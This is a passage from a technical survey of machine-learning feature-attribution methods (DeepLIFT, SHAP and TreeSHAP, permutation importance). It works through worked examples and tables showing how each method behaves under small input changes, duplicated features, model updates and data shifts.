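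The conclusion is right, but the multiplier M is not constant. For ReLU(x1 − 10) with a zero baseline, M is 1/11 at x1 = 11 and 2/12 at x1 = 12, although the ReLU is on at both points. If M stayed at 1/11, the score would rise by 1/11 between them, but it rises from 1 to 2.

A correct argument gives the stronger result that Rescale scores are Lipschitz near every input, including inputs on a region boundary, as long as no ReLU receives exactly 0 at the baseline. If a ReLU's baseline input z0 is not 0, its multiplier varies continuously with its current input, even where the ReLU switches on or off, and at a rate of at most 1/|z0|. Rescale scores are sums and products of such multipliers, weights and feature changes, so they are locally Lipschitz too.

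When a ReLU does receive 0 at the baseline, its multiplier is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and the scores can jump. For example, the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes max(x1, x2). It has a single layer of ReLUs, so with a zero baseline its DeepLIFT scores make the same jump as its Integrated Gradients scores, from (0, 1.001) at the input (1, 1.001) to (1.001, 0) at (1.001, 1). Sarpong and Commey mark DeepLIFT as continuous without conditions, but this example shows that it is not always continuous.

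Jumps are a particular risk in networks without biases, because every ReLU then receives an input of 0 at a zero baseline. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier preprint from the DeepLIFT group, notes that DeepLIFT then gives results similar to those of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that reduces to the gradient times the input when all activations are piecewise linear. In this case, Rescale scores jump wherever the gradient does, unless the feature's value is 0. DeepLIFT does avoid the jumps that biases cause in gradient methods, as the 2017 paper claims.

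With RevealCancel, the scores for the maximum no longer jump. They are (0.5, 0.501) at the first input and (0.501, 0.5) at the second. The jump returns if a separate linear unit computes x1 − x2.

Sengupta and colleagues say DeepSHAP is stable if its estimator is continuous, but that condition assumes most of what they set out to show. Averaging over a varied background does soften jumps, since few background inputs are likely to put a ReLU at exactly 0. But averaging doesn't help with duplicated features. If x1 and x2 are equal in every background row, x1 − x2 is always 0 there, so all the runs jump together. With half the rows at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), the Rescale version's attributions change from (0, 0.501) to (0.501, 0) between the two inputs above.

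### Duplicated features

Sengupta and colleagues' counterexample for the redundancy axiom (A2) is a linear model, w1x1 + w2x2, with unequal weights and a zero baseline. When x1 = x2, DeepLIFT scores the two copies in the ratio w1 : w2 rather than equally. This failure isn't specific to DeepLIFT. As with 3x1 + x2, any method with a zero baseline that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy must give these scores, including Integrated Gradients, and interventional SHAP keeps the same ratio.

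DeepLIFT can also give two copies of a feature unequal shares when the function is symmetric in them, which Integrated Gradients does not. Suppose we add the outputs of the first network in the table, applied to x1 and x3, and the second, applied to x2 and x3. The two networks compute the same function, so swapping x1 and x2 never changes the sum. But at (3, 3, 1), Rescale gives 1.5 to x1 and 2 to x2, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 to both. DeepLIFT guarantees equal shares only if the network itself also treats the copies alike.

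Rescale does satisfy preserved total if the merged network comes from summing the copies' weights. Suppose x1 and x2 have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Replace them with a single feature z, and in every first-layer unit give z the weight w1 + w2, where w1 and w2 are that unit's weights for the copies. Every unit then receives the same input as before, both at the baseline and at x, so no multiplier changes. The score of z is

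Δz × Σ (w1 + w2) m,

where Δz is the change in z, m is the multiplier from each first-layer unit to the output, and the sum runs over those units. This is the sum of the copies' old scores, and the other features keep theirs. DeepSHAP built on Rescale has the same property if the copies are equal in every background row. Integrated Gradients preserves the total however the merged network is built. With Rescale, an engineer who rewrites the merged model in another form may get a different total.

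RevealCancel can fail even when the weights are summed. An example is ReLU(2x1 − x2 + x3) at (1, 1, 1), where x1 and x2 are copies. Merging them into one input z gives ReLU(z + x3).

| Rule | Scores of x1, x2 and x3 | Copies' total | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 2, −1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RevealCancel | 5/3, −1/2, 5/6 | 7/6 | 1 |

Before the merger, p = 3 and n = −1, so the positive contributions get 5/2 and the negative one gets −1/2. Afterwards, p = 2 and n = 0. The merger moves an attribution of 1/6 from the copies to x3, which was not duplicated. This happens only when the copies' weights have opposite signs in some first-layer unit. Otherwise, the merger leaves p and n unchanged, and RevealCancel preserves the copies' total too.

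### Model updates

Under parameter closeness, Rescale satisfies the training-trajectory axiom (A3) in much the same conditions as it satisfies A1. Its multipliers vary continuously with the weights unless a ReLU receives 0 at both the baseline and the input. Sengupta and colleagues again require that no unit switches on or off, a stronger condition than Rescale needs.

Small changes can still add up while the function stays the same. The two networks in the table have the same architecture and differ only in their biases. Between them lies a whole family,

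ReLU(ReLU(x1 − s) − (1 − s) − ReLU(x2)), with s from 0 to 1,

and every member computes the same function. At (3, 1) the Rescale scores are (3 − s)/(2 − s) for x1 and −1/(2 − s) for x2, so they drift from (1.5, −0.5) to (2, −1) as s rises. The prediction error is the same for every s, so the data give training no reason to prefer one value over another. Two checkpoints could make identical predictions on every possible input and still have different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about training runs that reach different parameters for one function.

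A3 therefore fails under function closeness even when the outputs don't change at all, and there is no limit on how much the scores can change. The difference between the two networks always returns 0 but has scores of (−0.5, 0.5), so adding 100 times that difference to a model leaves its function unchanged and moves the two scores by −50 and 50. For Integrated Gradients, a limit on the function's curvature restricts how much the scores can change. No condition on the function alone can do this for Rescale, although completeness still fixes the total.

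### Shifted data

Sengupta and colleagues reuse the fixed-region argument for the distributional-robustness axiom (A4). As with Integrated Gradients, they consider only shrinking noise around one input, and here they also assume that the noisy copies almost always stay in the region. But a shifted dataset has points in many regions, and some points move from one region to another. Such crossings are often harmless. For example, if every x1 moves from 9 to 11, the average score for ReLU(x1 − 10) rises from 0 to 1, which is less than W1 = 2.

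The Lipschitz result for Rescale covers these cases. If the network and the baseline are fixed, the data are bounded and no ReLU has an input of 0 at the baseline, the scores have a single Lipschitz constant L over the range of the data, and the transport bound of L × W1 applies. L can be very large if some ReLU's input at the baseline is close to 0. In max(x1, x2 + 0.001), written as x2 + 0.001 + ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.001), the ReLU's input at the baseline is −0.001, and the Rescale scores are as sensitive as those of Integrated Gradients. With DeepSHAP, the background may shift along with the data.

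## SHAP and its variants

SHAP divides a prediction among the features with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players. A value function v gives each set S of features a number v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. To score feature i, put all d features in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much v rises when i joins. The score is the average rise over all d! orders:

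φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over the sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

φ_1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

In every order the rises add up to v(all features) − v(∅), so completeness holds whatever v is. The variants of SHAP all use this formula and differ only in v:

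- Baseline SHAP sets the absent features to their values in a single baseline.
- Interventional SHAP, which many papers call marginal SHAP, takes the absent features from a random background row and averages the output over the rows.
- Conditional SHAP averages the output over the data given the values of the features in S, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

For the model 3x1 + x2 at the input (1, 1), with data equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 1), the SHAP variants give three different attributions.

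| Variant | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | (3, 1) |
| Interventional | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Conditional | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | (1, 1) |

The Shapley formula is linear in v, so interventional scores are the average of the baseline scores computed with each background row as the baseline. Both methods evaluate the model at composite inputs, which take some values from x and the rest from the baseline or a background row.

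### TreeSHAP

The Shapley formula involves 2^d sets of features, which is too many to compute directly for most models. For decision trees and tree ensembles, TreeSHAP avoids enumerating these sets by working through the branches of each tree. It has two versions, and the older one uses its own value function.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026), a paper on fast computation, compactly defines that older, path-dependent version. At a split on a present feature, the algorithm follows the branch that x would take. At a split on an absent feature, it averages the two branches, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way. It needs no background data because the tree already stores these shares.

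Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 40% of the data, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 10%. The model returns 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. A tree can compute this by testing x1 first and then, if x1 = 1, testing x2. At the input (1, 1):

- With only x1 present, the algorithm takes the x1 = 1 branch and then averages over x2. Of the training rows in that branch, 80% have x2 = 1, so v({1}) = 0.8, the correct conditional value.
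- With only x2 present, it averages the two branches at the root, and v({2}) = 0.5, which is the interventional value.

With v(∅) = 0.4 and v({1, 2}) = 1, the scores are (0.45, 0.15). A tree that tests x2 first computes the same function, but its scores are (0.15, 0.45). Exact interventional SHAP and exact conditional SHAP both give (0.3, 0.3) for either tree.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore breaks implementation invariance. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this with two trees that make the same predictions but have different top-ranked features. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of trees with identical predictions, where the score of one feature changes sign. Lundberg and his co-authors meant the algorithm to estimate conditional SHAP. *Shapley Computations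 Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the error in that estimate to the branch shares, which are correct only if the features at the splits are independent of the others.

The newer version, which recent releases use by default, computes interventional SHAP from a background dataset and depends only on the function. Its running time is proportional to the number of background rows, and Filom and colleagues report that the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 of them.

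### The dispute over interventional and conditional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for interventional values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as a person's income, from the number entered into the program. The program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features affect each other in the world. Setting the inputs in S by hand leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is exactly the interventional v(S). Observing an input is different because it carries information about the other inputs. On this view, the independence assumption that Lundberg and Lee offered as an approximation gives the right quantity, and attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately make it worse.

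Janzing and colleagues give the example of the model f(x1, x2) = x1 on data in which x2 always equals x1 and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives (0.5, 0), while conditional SHAP gives (0.25, 0.25), assigning half the credit to a feature the model ignores. They explain that the Shapley value satisfies the dummy axiom for the value function v, not for the model f. Learning x2 changes the expected output, so x2 affects the conditional v even though f never uses it.

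Aas, Jullum and Løland advocate conditional values because these account for the dependence between features, and so avoid impossible inputs such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Conditional values can also suit a scientist who studies the data, as in the gene test of Chen and colleagues. One reason, given in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021), is that if an outcome equals f(X) plus noise independent of the features, the conditional scores of the model equal those of the outcome itself.

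Conditional Shapley values remain hard to compute. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) lists two packages that estimate them, shapr and xplainfi, but neither provides confidence intervals with established coverage for the resulting importances.

The causal argument correctly describes what a program does with its inputs, but it doesn't show that the program's behaviour on impossible inputs is worth knowing. Miroshnikov and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, base the choice on the explanation's purpose. In the United States, for example, lenders must tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. Telling applicants that a feature counted against them when the model never used it would misinform them, so interventional values fit this case better.

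### Small changes in the input

Interventional SHAP satisfies the stability axiom (A1) for any Lipschitz model. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and the input changes by δ.

1. Each composite input changes by at most ‖δ‖, so the model's output there changes by at most L‖δ‖. The average v(S) changes by no more than that.
2. A rise v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is a difference of two such averages, so it changes by at most 2L‖δ‖.
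3. A score is an average of rises, so it also changes by at most 2L‖δ‖. The vector of all d scores changes by at most 2√d · L‖δ‖.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves this bound, which also covers baseline SHAP. Unlike Integrated Gradients, SHAP does not jump at the kinks of a ReLU network, because the network is Lipschitz there. For max(x1, x2) with a zero baseline, moving the input from (1, 1.001) to (1.001, 1) changes the SHAP scores only from (0.5, 0.501) to (0.501, 0.5).

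The bound can still be too large to be useful, because L can be large in a deep network. Lin and colleagues trained networks on wine-quality data and handwritten digits with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. As weight decay increased, the SHAP scores became steadily more stable under noise.

Conditional SHAP needs a further assumption, because a change in x_S also changes the distribution of the absent features. If outputs never exceed B in magnitude and the conditional distributions change by at most M‖δ‖ in total variation, then L + 2BM replaces L in the bound. The L term accounts for the change in the model's output when the absent features keep their old distribution, and the 2BM term accounts for the change in that distribution.

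Without such an M, conditional scores can jump even for a simple model. Suppose x1 is a person's age and x2 is 1 if they hold a permit. Half the people are below the legal age, and 10% of them hold a permit. The other half are above it, and 90% of them hold one. The model returns x2 and ignores age. For a permit holder just below the legal age, v({1}) = 0.1 and the conditional scores are (−0.2, 0.7). For one just above it, v({1}) = 0.9 and the conditional scores are (0.2, 0.3). The prediction is 1 in both cases, and the interventional scores stay at (0, 0.5).

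For Gaussian features, Lin and colleagues derive a value of M from the covariance matrix. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, M is ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)), which is 0 for independent features, about 5 at ρ = 0.99, and infinite at ρ = 1. This value is pessimistic, because in their tests on a logistic regression, conditional scores changed more than interventional ones but the changes stayed finite even when two features were identical.

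Sengupta and colleagues say that SHAP satisfies A1 only if the model is smooth, the background distribution is continuous and the conditional expectations are stable. Their proof concerns conditional SHAP, which does need some conditions of this kind. These conditions are stricter than interventional SHAP requires, because the argument above holds for a model with kinks and for any finite set of background rows.

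Tree models fail A1 for a different reason, which is that their outputs change in steps and so have no Lipschitz constant. Filom and colleagues prove that the interventional scores of a tree ensemble are constant within each cell of the grid formed by extending every split threshold across the input space. The scores can therefore jump at a cell boundary even if the prediction stays the same. Take a tree that returns 1 if x1 or x2 exceeds 1, with a zero baseline. At (0.999, 2) the scores are (0, 1), and at (1.001, 2) they are (0.5, 0.5), although the output is 1 at both inputs. A test that adds small random noise may stay inside one cell and find perfect stability.

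For a Lipschitz model with a fixed background, the transport argument also shows that average interventional scores change by at most 2√d · L · W1 when the explained data shifts. If the background shifts, however, an input's scores can change even when the input stays the same.

### Duplicated features

Sengupta and colleagues claim in Proposition 60 that exact SHAP violates the redundancy axiom (A2). Their example is the model h(x1) + h(x2) + λx1x2, where x2 = αx1 + √(1 − α²)Z is a near-copy of x1. They argue that the gap between the two scores need not vanish as α approaches 1, but they don't compute the limit.

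In this example the gap does vanish. With two features, the Shapley formula gives φ_1 − φ_2 = v({1}) − v({2}). Take h(t) = t, λ = 1, and standard normal x1 and Z. Given x1, the average of x2 is αx1, and given x2, the average of x1 is αx2. For conditional SHAP, the gap is therefore

φ_1 − φ_2 = (1 + α)(x1 − x2) + α(x1² − x2²).

Both terms shrink as x2 approaches x1. The variance of the gap is about 0.157 at α = 0.99 and 0.0016 at α = 0.9999, and it approaches 0 in the limit. The interventional gap is x1 − x2, which also approaches 0.

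In conditional SHAP, as the copy becomes exact, knowing either feature amounts to knowing both, so v({1}) and v({2}) approach the same number. This argument covers any continuous model of two such features that doesn't grow too fast, even one that weights them unequally, such as 3x1 + x2. The proposition's proof fails, but its conclusion still holds if A2 refers to the unchanged survivor, a reading close to the formal axiom in the same paper.

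The versions of A2 differ clearly for exact copies. Let x1 and x2 be identical and equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average output of 3x1 + x2 is then 0. Merging the two features into z gives the model 4z, and z gets a score of 4 at z = 1.

| Version of the axiom | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | No: 3 and 1 | Yes: 2 and 2 |
| Unchanged survivor | No: 3 before, 4 after | No: 2 before, 4 after |
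| Zero for the copy | No: 1 | No: 2 |
| Preserved total | Yes here, but not in general | Yes here, but not in general |

Conditional SHAP always gives exact copies equal scores, since adding either one to a set of known features conveys the same information. Interventional SHAP gives them equal scores when swapping the copies never changes the model's output. For features that are not copies, a symmetric model doesn't guarantee equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model x1 + x2, where the features are independent, x1 is 2 with probability p and otherwise 1, and x2 is 2 with probability q and otherwise 1. When both features are 2, their scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ if p ≠ q. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as a failure of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a value further from its average should get more credit for moving the output away from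 its average.

When a quantity appears in many copies, splitting its credit equally can rank every copy below a less important feature. Suppose one quantity contributes 4 to a prediction and an independent feature contributes 1. If the data contain ten copies of the first quantity, conditional SHAP gives each copy 0.4, so all ten rank below the independent feature. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn about this dilution and recommend scoring groups of dependent features together.

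Both kinds of SHAP can violate preserved total when a third feature interacts with the copies. One example is the model x1x3, where x1 and x3 are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), v(∅) = 0.25, v({1}) = v({3}) = 0.5 and v({1, 3}) = 1, so each feature scores 0.375. If we add x2, an exact copy of x1, the models x1x3 and x1x2x3 give the same outputs on the data, and training could produce either.

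| Method and model | x1 | x2 | x3 | Copies' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before duplication | 0.375 | – | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Conditional, either model | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| Interventional, x1x3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Interventional, x1x2x3 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.417 |

The conditional result follows from averaging over random orders. The feature x3 adds 0.25 when it comes first and 0.5 when at least one copy of x1 comes before it. It comes first in half the orders when there is one copy of x1 and in a third when there are two, so its average contribution rises from 0.375 to 0.417. With very many copies, that average would approach 0.5, leaving 0.25 for the copies together. A data engineer could raise x3's score by storing x1 in several columns, without changing the model.

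Interventional SHAP preserves the total if the model is a sum of terms that each use at most one of the copies. By linearity, each term can be scored separately, and a copy scores zero in any term that doesn't use it. The product x1x2x3 violates this condition.

SHAP handles redundant features better than Integrated Gradients when their relation is nonlinear. If x2 = x1², replacing x2x3 with the equivalent x1²x3 raises the combined Integrated Gradients score of x1 and x2 at (1, 1, 1) from 1/2 to 2/3. Baseline SHAP with a zero baseline gives 1/2 both times, because it uses only the features' input and baseline values, not the values between them.

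### Model updates

Interventional SHAP satisfies the training-trajectory axiom (A3) under function closeness, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT do not. Suppose the outputs of two models never differ by more than η. Then their averages v(S) differ by at most η for every S, and each rise v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) differs by at most 2η. A score is an average of these rises, so it also differs by at most 2η. The factor of 2 is necessary. If an update adds 0.01 to the output whenever x1 has its current value and subtracts 0.01 whenever x1 has its baseline value, the baseline SHAP score of x1 rises by 0.02.

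Adding (1/n) sin(5n(x1 − x2)) with n = 100 to x1 + x2 moved the Integrated Gradients scores at (1, 1) to (6, −4), but it moves the baseline SHAP scores only from (1, 1) to about (0.995, 1.005). No limit on curvature is needed, because SHAP uses outputs, not derivatives. Models with similar weights also get similar SHAP scores, provided that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the outputs at the composite inputs.

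Lin and colleagues prove the same result for a wide class of removal-based methods, which compare the model's outputs with and without certain features. For the Shapley value, their bound on the whole vector of scores is 2√d · η. The same bound holds for leave-one-out scores, which remove one feature at a time, and for the Banzhaf value, which gives every set S equal weight but does not satisfy completeness. Path-dependent TreeSHAP has no such guarantee, since the two trees above have η = 0 but reversed scores.

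The bound is of little use when the two models differ greatly at only a few inputs. For example, if retraining moves a tree's split from 1 to 1.01, the outputs for inputs between the two thresholds change by a full step. Lin and colleagues give a finer bound that covers this case. If the two models differ by at most η on a share q of the composite inputs for a set S, and their outputs never exceed B in magnitude, then v(S) changes by at most qη + 2B(1 − q). With q = 0.99, η = 0 and B = 1, v(S) changes by at most 0.02.

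The same formula shows why closeness on the data alone does not guarantee similar interventional SHAP scores. Composite inputs may lie far from any real row, so q can be small even if the models agree on every row. Lin and colleagues tested this with two logistic regressions on four features, the first two of which were identical. Their coefficients were (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), so they made the same predictions on the data. The models' conditional scores were almost equal, but their baseline and interventional scores could differ widely. As the researchers lowered the correlation between the first two features, the models' predictions diverged and the advantage of conditional SHAP shrank.

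An example from Miroshnikov and colleagues shows that the effect has no limit. Let x1 and x2 be readings of the same quantity, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.0001, and let both average 0. On such data, the model 100(x1 − x2) typically returns values within about 0.014 of 0, so it is almost indistinguishable from a model that always returns 0. At (1, 1), its interventional scores are (100, −100).

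This freedom also allows deception. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that someone can change a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs so that interventional SHAP no longer reveals its reliance on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues found that conditional removal can still reveal this reliance.

If two models give similar outputs on the inputs that can occur, their conditional SHAP scores are also similar. The value function averages only over those inputs, so each score differs between the models by at most twice their largest output difference on them. Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that the mean squared change in the whole vector of scores is no greater than the mean squared change in the outputs. Small changes can still reverse the ranking of two features with nearly equal scores, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends its result on ranking flips to conditional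 SHAP when correlated features have equal effects.

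## Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the same model's error grows. In theory, a shuffle replaces feature i with a value X′_i drawn independently of the rest of the row, so the score is

PI_i = E[ℓ(f(X with X′_i in place of X_i), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

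where Y is the true outcome and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two averages instead of subtracting them, so a score of 2 means that the loss doubles. In either form the method needs true outcomes, and completeness does not apply because the scores have no fixed total.

### Small changes in the input

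Permutation importance is computed over a whole dataset, so there is no single input to perturb and the stability axiom (A1) holds trivially. To apply the axiom non-trivially, Sengupta and colleagues define a local version, which redraws feature i in one row and subtracts the row's original loss from its average loss after the redraws. Suppose the features have mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is the squared error, and the model 3x1 + x2 predicts every outcome exactly. The local score of x1 is then 9(1 + x1²), which rises from 18 at x1 = 1 to 19.89 at x1 = 1.1. Its average over the data is 18, which is the global score.

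The local version satisfies A1 if the model and the loss are both Lipschitz near the input. Kinks in the model don't break this because the method uses no gradients. However, the proof uses the same outcome to compute the losses at neighbouring inputs. If the model returns x1 and the true outcome switches from 0 to 1 as x1 passes 1, the local score jumps from 0 to 2 there, even though the model is smooth.

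### Duplicated features

For a linear model with squared error, the score has a simple formula. Suppose feature i has coefficient β and the model's only errors are independent noise ε with mean 0. Redrawing the feature changes the prediction by β(X′ − X), so the expected squared error rises from E[ε²] to E[ε²] + β²E[(X′ − X)²]. Since X and X′ are independent and have the same variance, E[(X′ − X)²] = 2 Var(X), and the score is

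PI_i = 2β² Var(X_i).

If x1 and x2 are identical and have variance 1, the four models below make the same predictions on the data.

| Model | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x1 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 3x1 + x2 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 2x1 + 2x2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 14x1 − 10x2 | 392 | 200 | 592 |

Permutation importance violates all four versions of the redundancy axiom (A2) on the model 3x1 + x2, where x2 is a copy of x1. The copies get unequal scores, the duplicate's score is nonzero, and merging the copies raises the remaining feature's score from 18 to 32. Merging also changes the total, because 3² + 1² is less than 4². Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all preserve the total for this model.

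If n copies share the weight equally, each has a coefficient of 4/n and a score of 32/n², so the total falls to 32/n. Ten copies score 0.32 each, less than an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5. Conditional SHAP also reduces each copy's credit, but for a linear model the copies' total credit stays the same.

Shuffling the copies together as a block gives a score of 32 for every model in the table. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* that the block's score can't be worked out from the individual scores. For example, 3x1 + x2 and 3x1 − x2 both have individual scores of (18, 2), but their block scores are 32 and 8.

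The formula contains no correlation. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove a more general result: if the outcome is a sum of separate functions f_j(X_j) plus noise, and the model has learned that sum, feature j scores 2 Var(f_j(X_j)). Correlation therefore matters only through what the model learns. For p features with variance 1, pairwise correlation c and the same covariance τ with the outcome, the best linear fit gives each feature a score of

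2 (τ / (1 − c + pc))².

With τ = 4, the total approaches 32/p as c approaches 1, which matches the calculation for exact copies. Negative correlation raises the scores instead. With two features and c = −0.5, each score is four times its value without correlation.

The scores fall because training has already split the weight between the features. Gregorutti and colleagues instead say that the error rises little after a shuffle because the other feature carries similar information. That can't be the reason, because the model stays fixed during the shuffle. For example, shuffling x1 reduces the accuracy of the model 4x1 by the same amount whether or not the data contain a perfect copy of x1.

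The effect can mislead anyone who selects features by their scores. In one of their examples, two features each have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome and 0.9 with each other, while four independent features each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. By the formula, each of the two strongest features scores 38% as much as each of the other four, so a single ranking puts the best feature fifth. Removing the lowest-ranked feature, which is its near-copy, then retraining and ranking again puts the best feature first, because the near-copy no longer lowers its score.

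### Extrapolation

Shuffling one of two correlated features creates inputs unlike any in the data. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model that uses both sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. If two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference is 0.45 in the data but 1.41 after a shuffle. The score then depends on how the model extrapolates to inputs where it had no training data.

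When two features are exact copies, the data don't constrain how a model behaves where they differ. For example, the model 4x1 + k(x1 − x2)² returns 4x1 whenever x1 = x2, so every value of k fits the data equally well. But if the features are standard normal, the permutation importance of x2 is 12k², which is 0 for k = 0 and 1,200 for k = 10.

*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) reports a test of this on an outcome that was a linear function of ten features plus slight noise. The first five features each had a coefficient of 1, and only x1 and x2 were correlated, at 0.9. By the formula, the first five should tie, and with linear regression they did. Random forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked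 them correctly.

A smaller simulation shows the mechanism in forests. The outcome depended only on x1, and x2 was correlated with x1. A decision tree divides the whole input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each box. A box that covers a corner with no data, such as high x1 and low x2, must also include training points from elsewhere. In some trees, those points have low values of both features, and in others they have high values of both. Shuffling x2 moves many rows into such corners, so the forest's predictions change even though x2 has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks have a different problem. The predictions of 100 networks trained on data of this kind disagreed more the farther the inputs were from the training data.

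### Conditional permutation and refitting

Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives, including two that avoid the impossible inputs. Conditional permutation redraws a feature given the values of all the others, so the new rows resemble real ones. The leave-out method trains a new model without the feature and measures how much the error grows. For a linear regression whose features are linearly related, both methods replace the feature's variance with its residual variance, the part that the other features can't predict. The conditional score is 2β² times the residual variance, and the leave-out score is about half that.

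If two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ, each has a residual variance of 1 − ρ² given the other. For the model 3x1 + x2 with ρ = 0.99, the conditional scores are about 0.36 and 0.04. If the features are exact copies, both scores are 0.

| Version of A2, for 3x1 + x2 | Conditional permutation | Leaving out and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Yes: 0 and 0 | Yes: 0 and 0 |
| Unchanged survivor | No: 0 before, 32 after | No: 0 before, 16 after |
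| Zero for the copy | Yes, but the original gets 0 too | Yes, but the original gets 0 too |
| Preserved total | No: 0 instead of 32 | No: 0 instead of 16 |

Even in the model 4x1, which uses only x1, x1 has a conditional score of 0, because redrawing it given its copy returns the same value. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats this as a serious underestimate of importance. The criticism is fair if the aim is to learn what the model relies on. For removing features, 0 is the right score for each copy alone, but removing both raises the squared error by 16. Conditional permutation also gives 0 to any feature that the model ignores, unlike conditional SHAP, which gave one such feature an importance of 1.28 in a simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*.

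The difficult part of conditional permutation is redrawing a feature given the others. A common shortcut is to predict the feature from the others by regression, shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions. This works only if the residuals are independent of the other features, which *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes as a restrictive assumption that holds for Gaussian data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, first convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale and convert back. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the data if the converted features are jointly Gaussian, a condition called a Gaussian copula.

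Borgonovo and colleagues also repeated the ten-feature test. For the true function, the conditional score of x1 is 0.1667 without correlation and 0.0332 at a correlation of 0.9. At 0.9, their method gave scores close to 0.0332 for linear regression and a neural network. With ordinary shuffles, the scores for those two models stayed near 0.1667, and the random forest's score was higher. They count all three as departures from the ground truth. But the ordinary permutation score of the true function is 0.1667 at any correlation, because it is twice the variance of a uniform feature on [0, 1], which is 1/12. Only the forest's excess over 0.1667 suggests extrapolation, and the gap between 0.1667 and 0.0332 comes from the different definitions of the two scores. The neural network's good result also conflicts with Hooker and Mentch's, so the size of the problem probably depends on how the network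 is trained.

*TRIP* (2025) introduces a statistical test to detect scores inflated by extrapolation. In its simulations, correlated features had much higher ordinary scores than conditional scores, and the paper treats this gap as a sign of inflation. Part of the gap would exist even if the model had learned the true function.

Extrapolation can still badly distort importance scores on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions on 506 Boston housing records. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the mean squared error by about 220, although predicting the average price for every house would give an error of only 84. ZN's score fell to 0.72 with their conditional method and was 54 with a second method based on knockoffs (synthetic features that mimic the real ones). Both methods estimate the same quantity under a Gaussian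 copula, so either that assumption fails here or at least one estimate is poor. SHAP also produced an extreme score on the same model, assigning 448 to the property-tax rate of a house whose predicted price was 6.

Refitting avoids the redraw, but it explains a different model. In a variant tested on hourly bike rentals, Hooker and Mentch shuffled a feature and then trained a new forest. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low under this variant. The low rank shows that other features can largely replace temperature, but not how much the original forest relied on it.

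Recent work on conditional permutation has focused on detecting null features, which add no information about the outcome once the other features are known. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) introduced a property called double robustness, which means that either a good model or a good conditional sampler is enough to detect null features, even if the other is poor. An exact model does not depend on a null feature, so replacing the feature's values leaves the loss unchanged. With an exact sampler, replacing those values produces rows with the same distribution as the real ones, outcomes included, so even a bad model has the same average loss.

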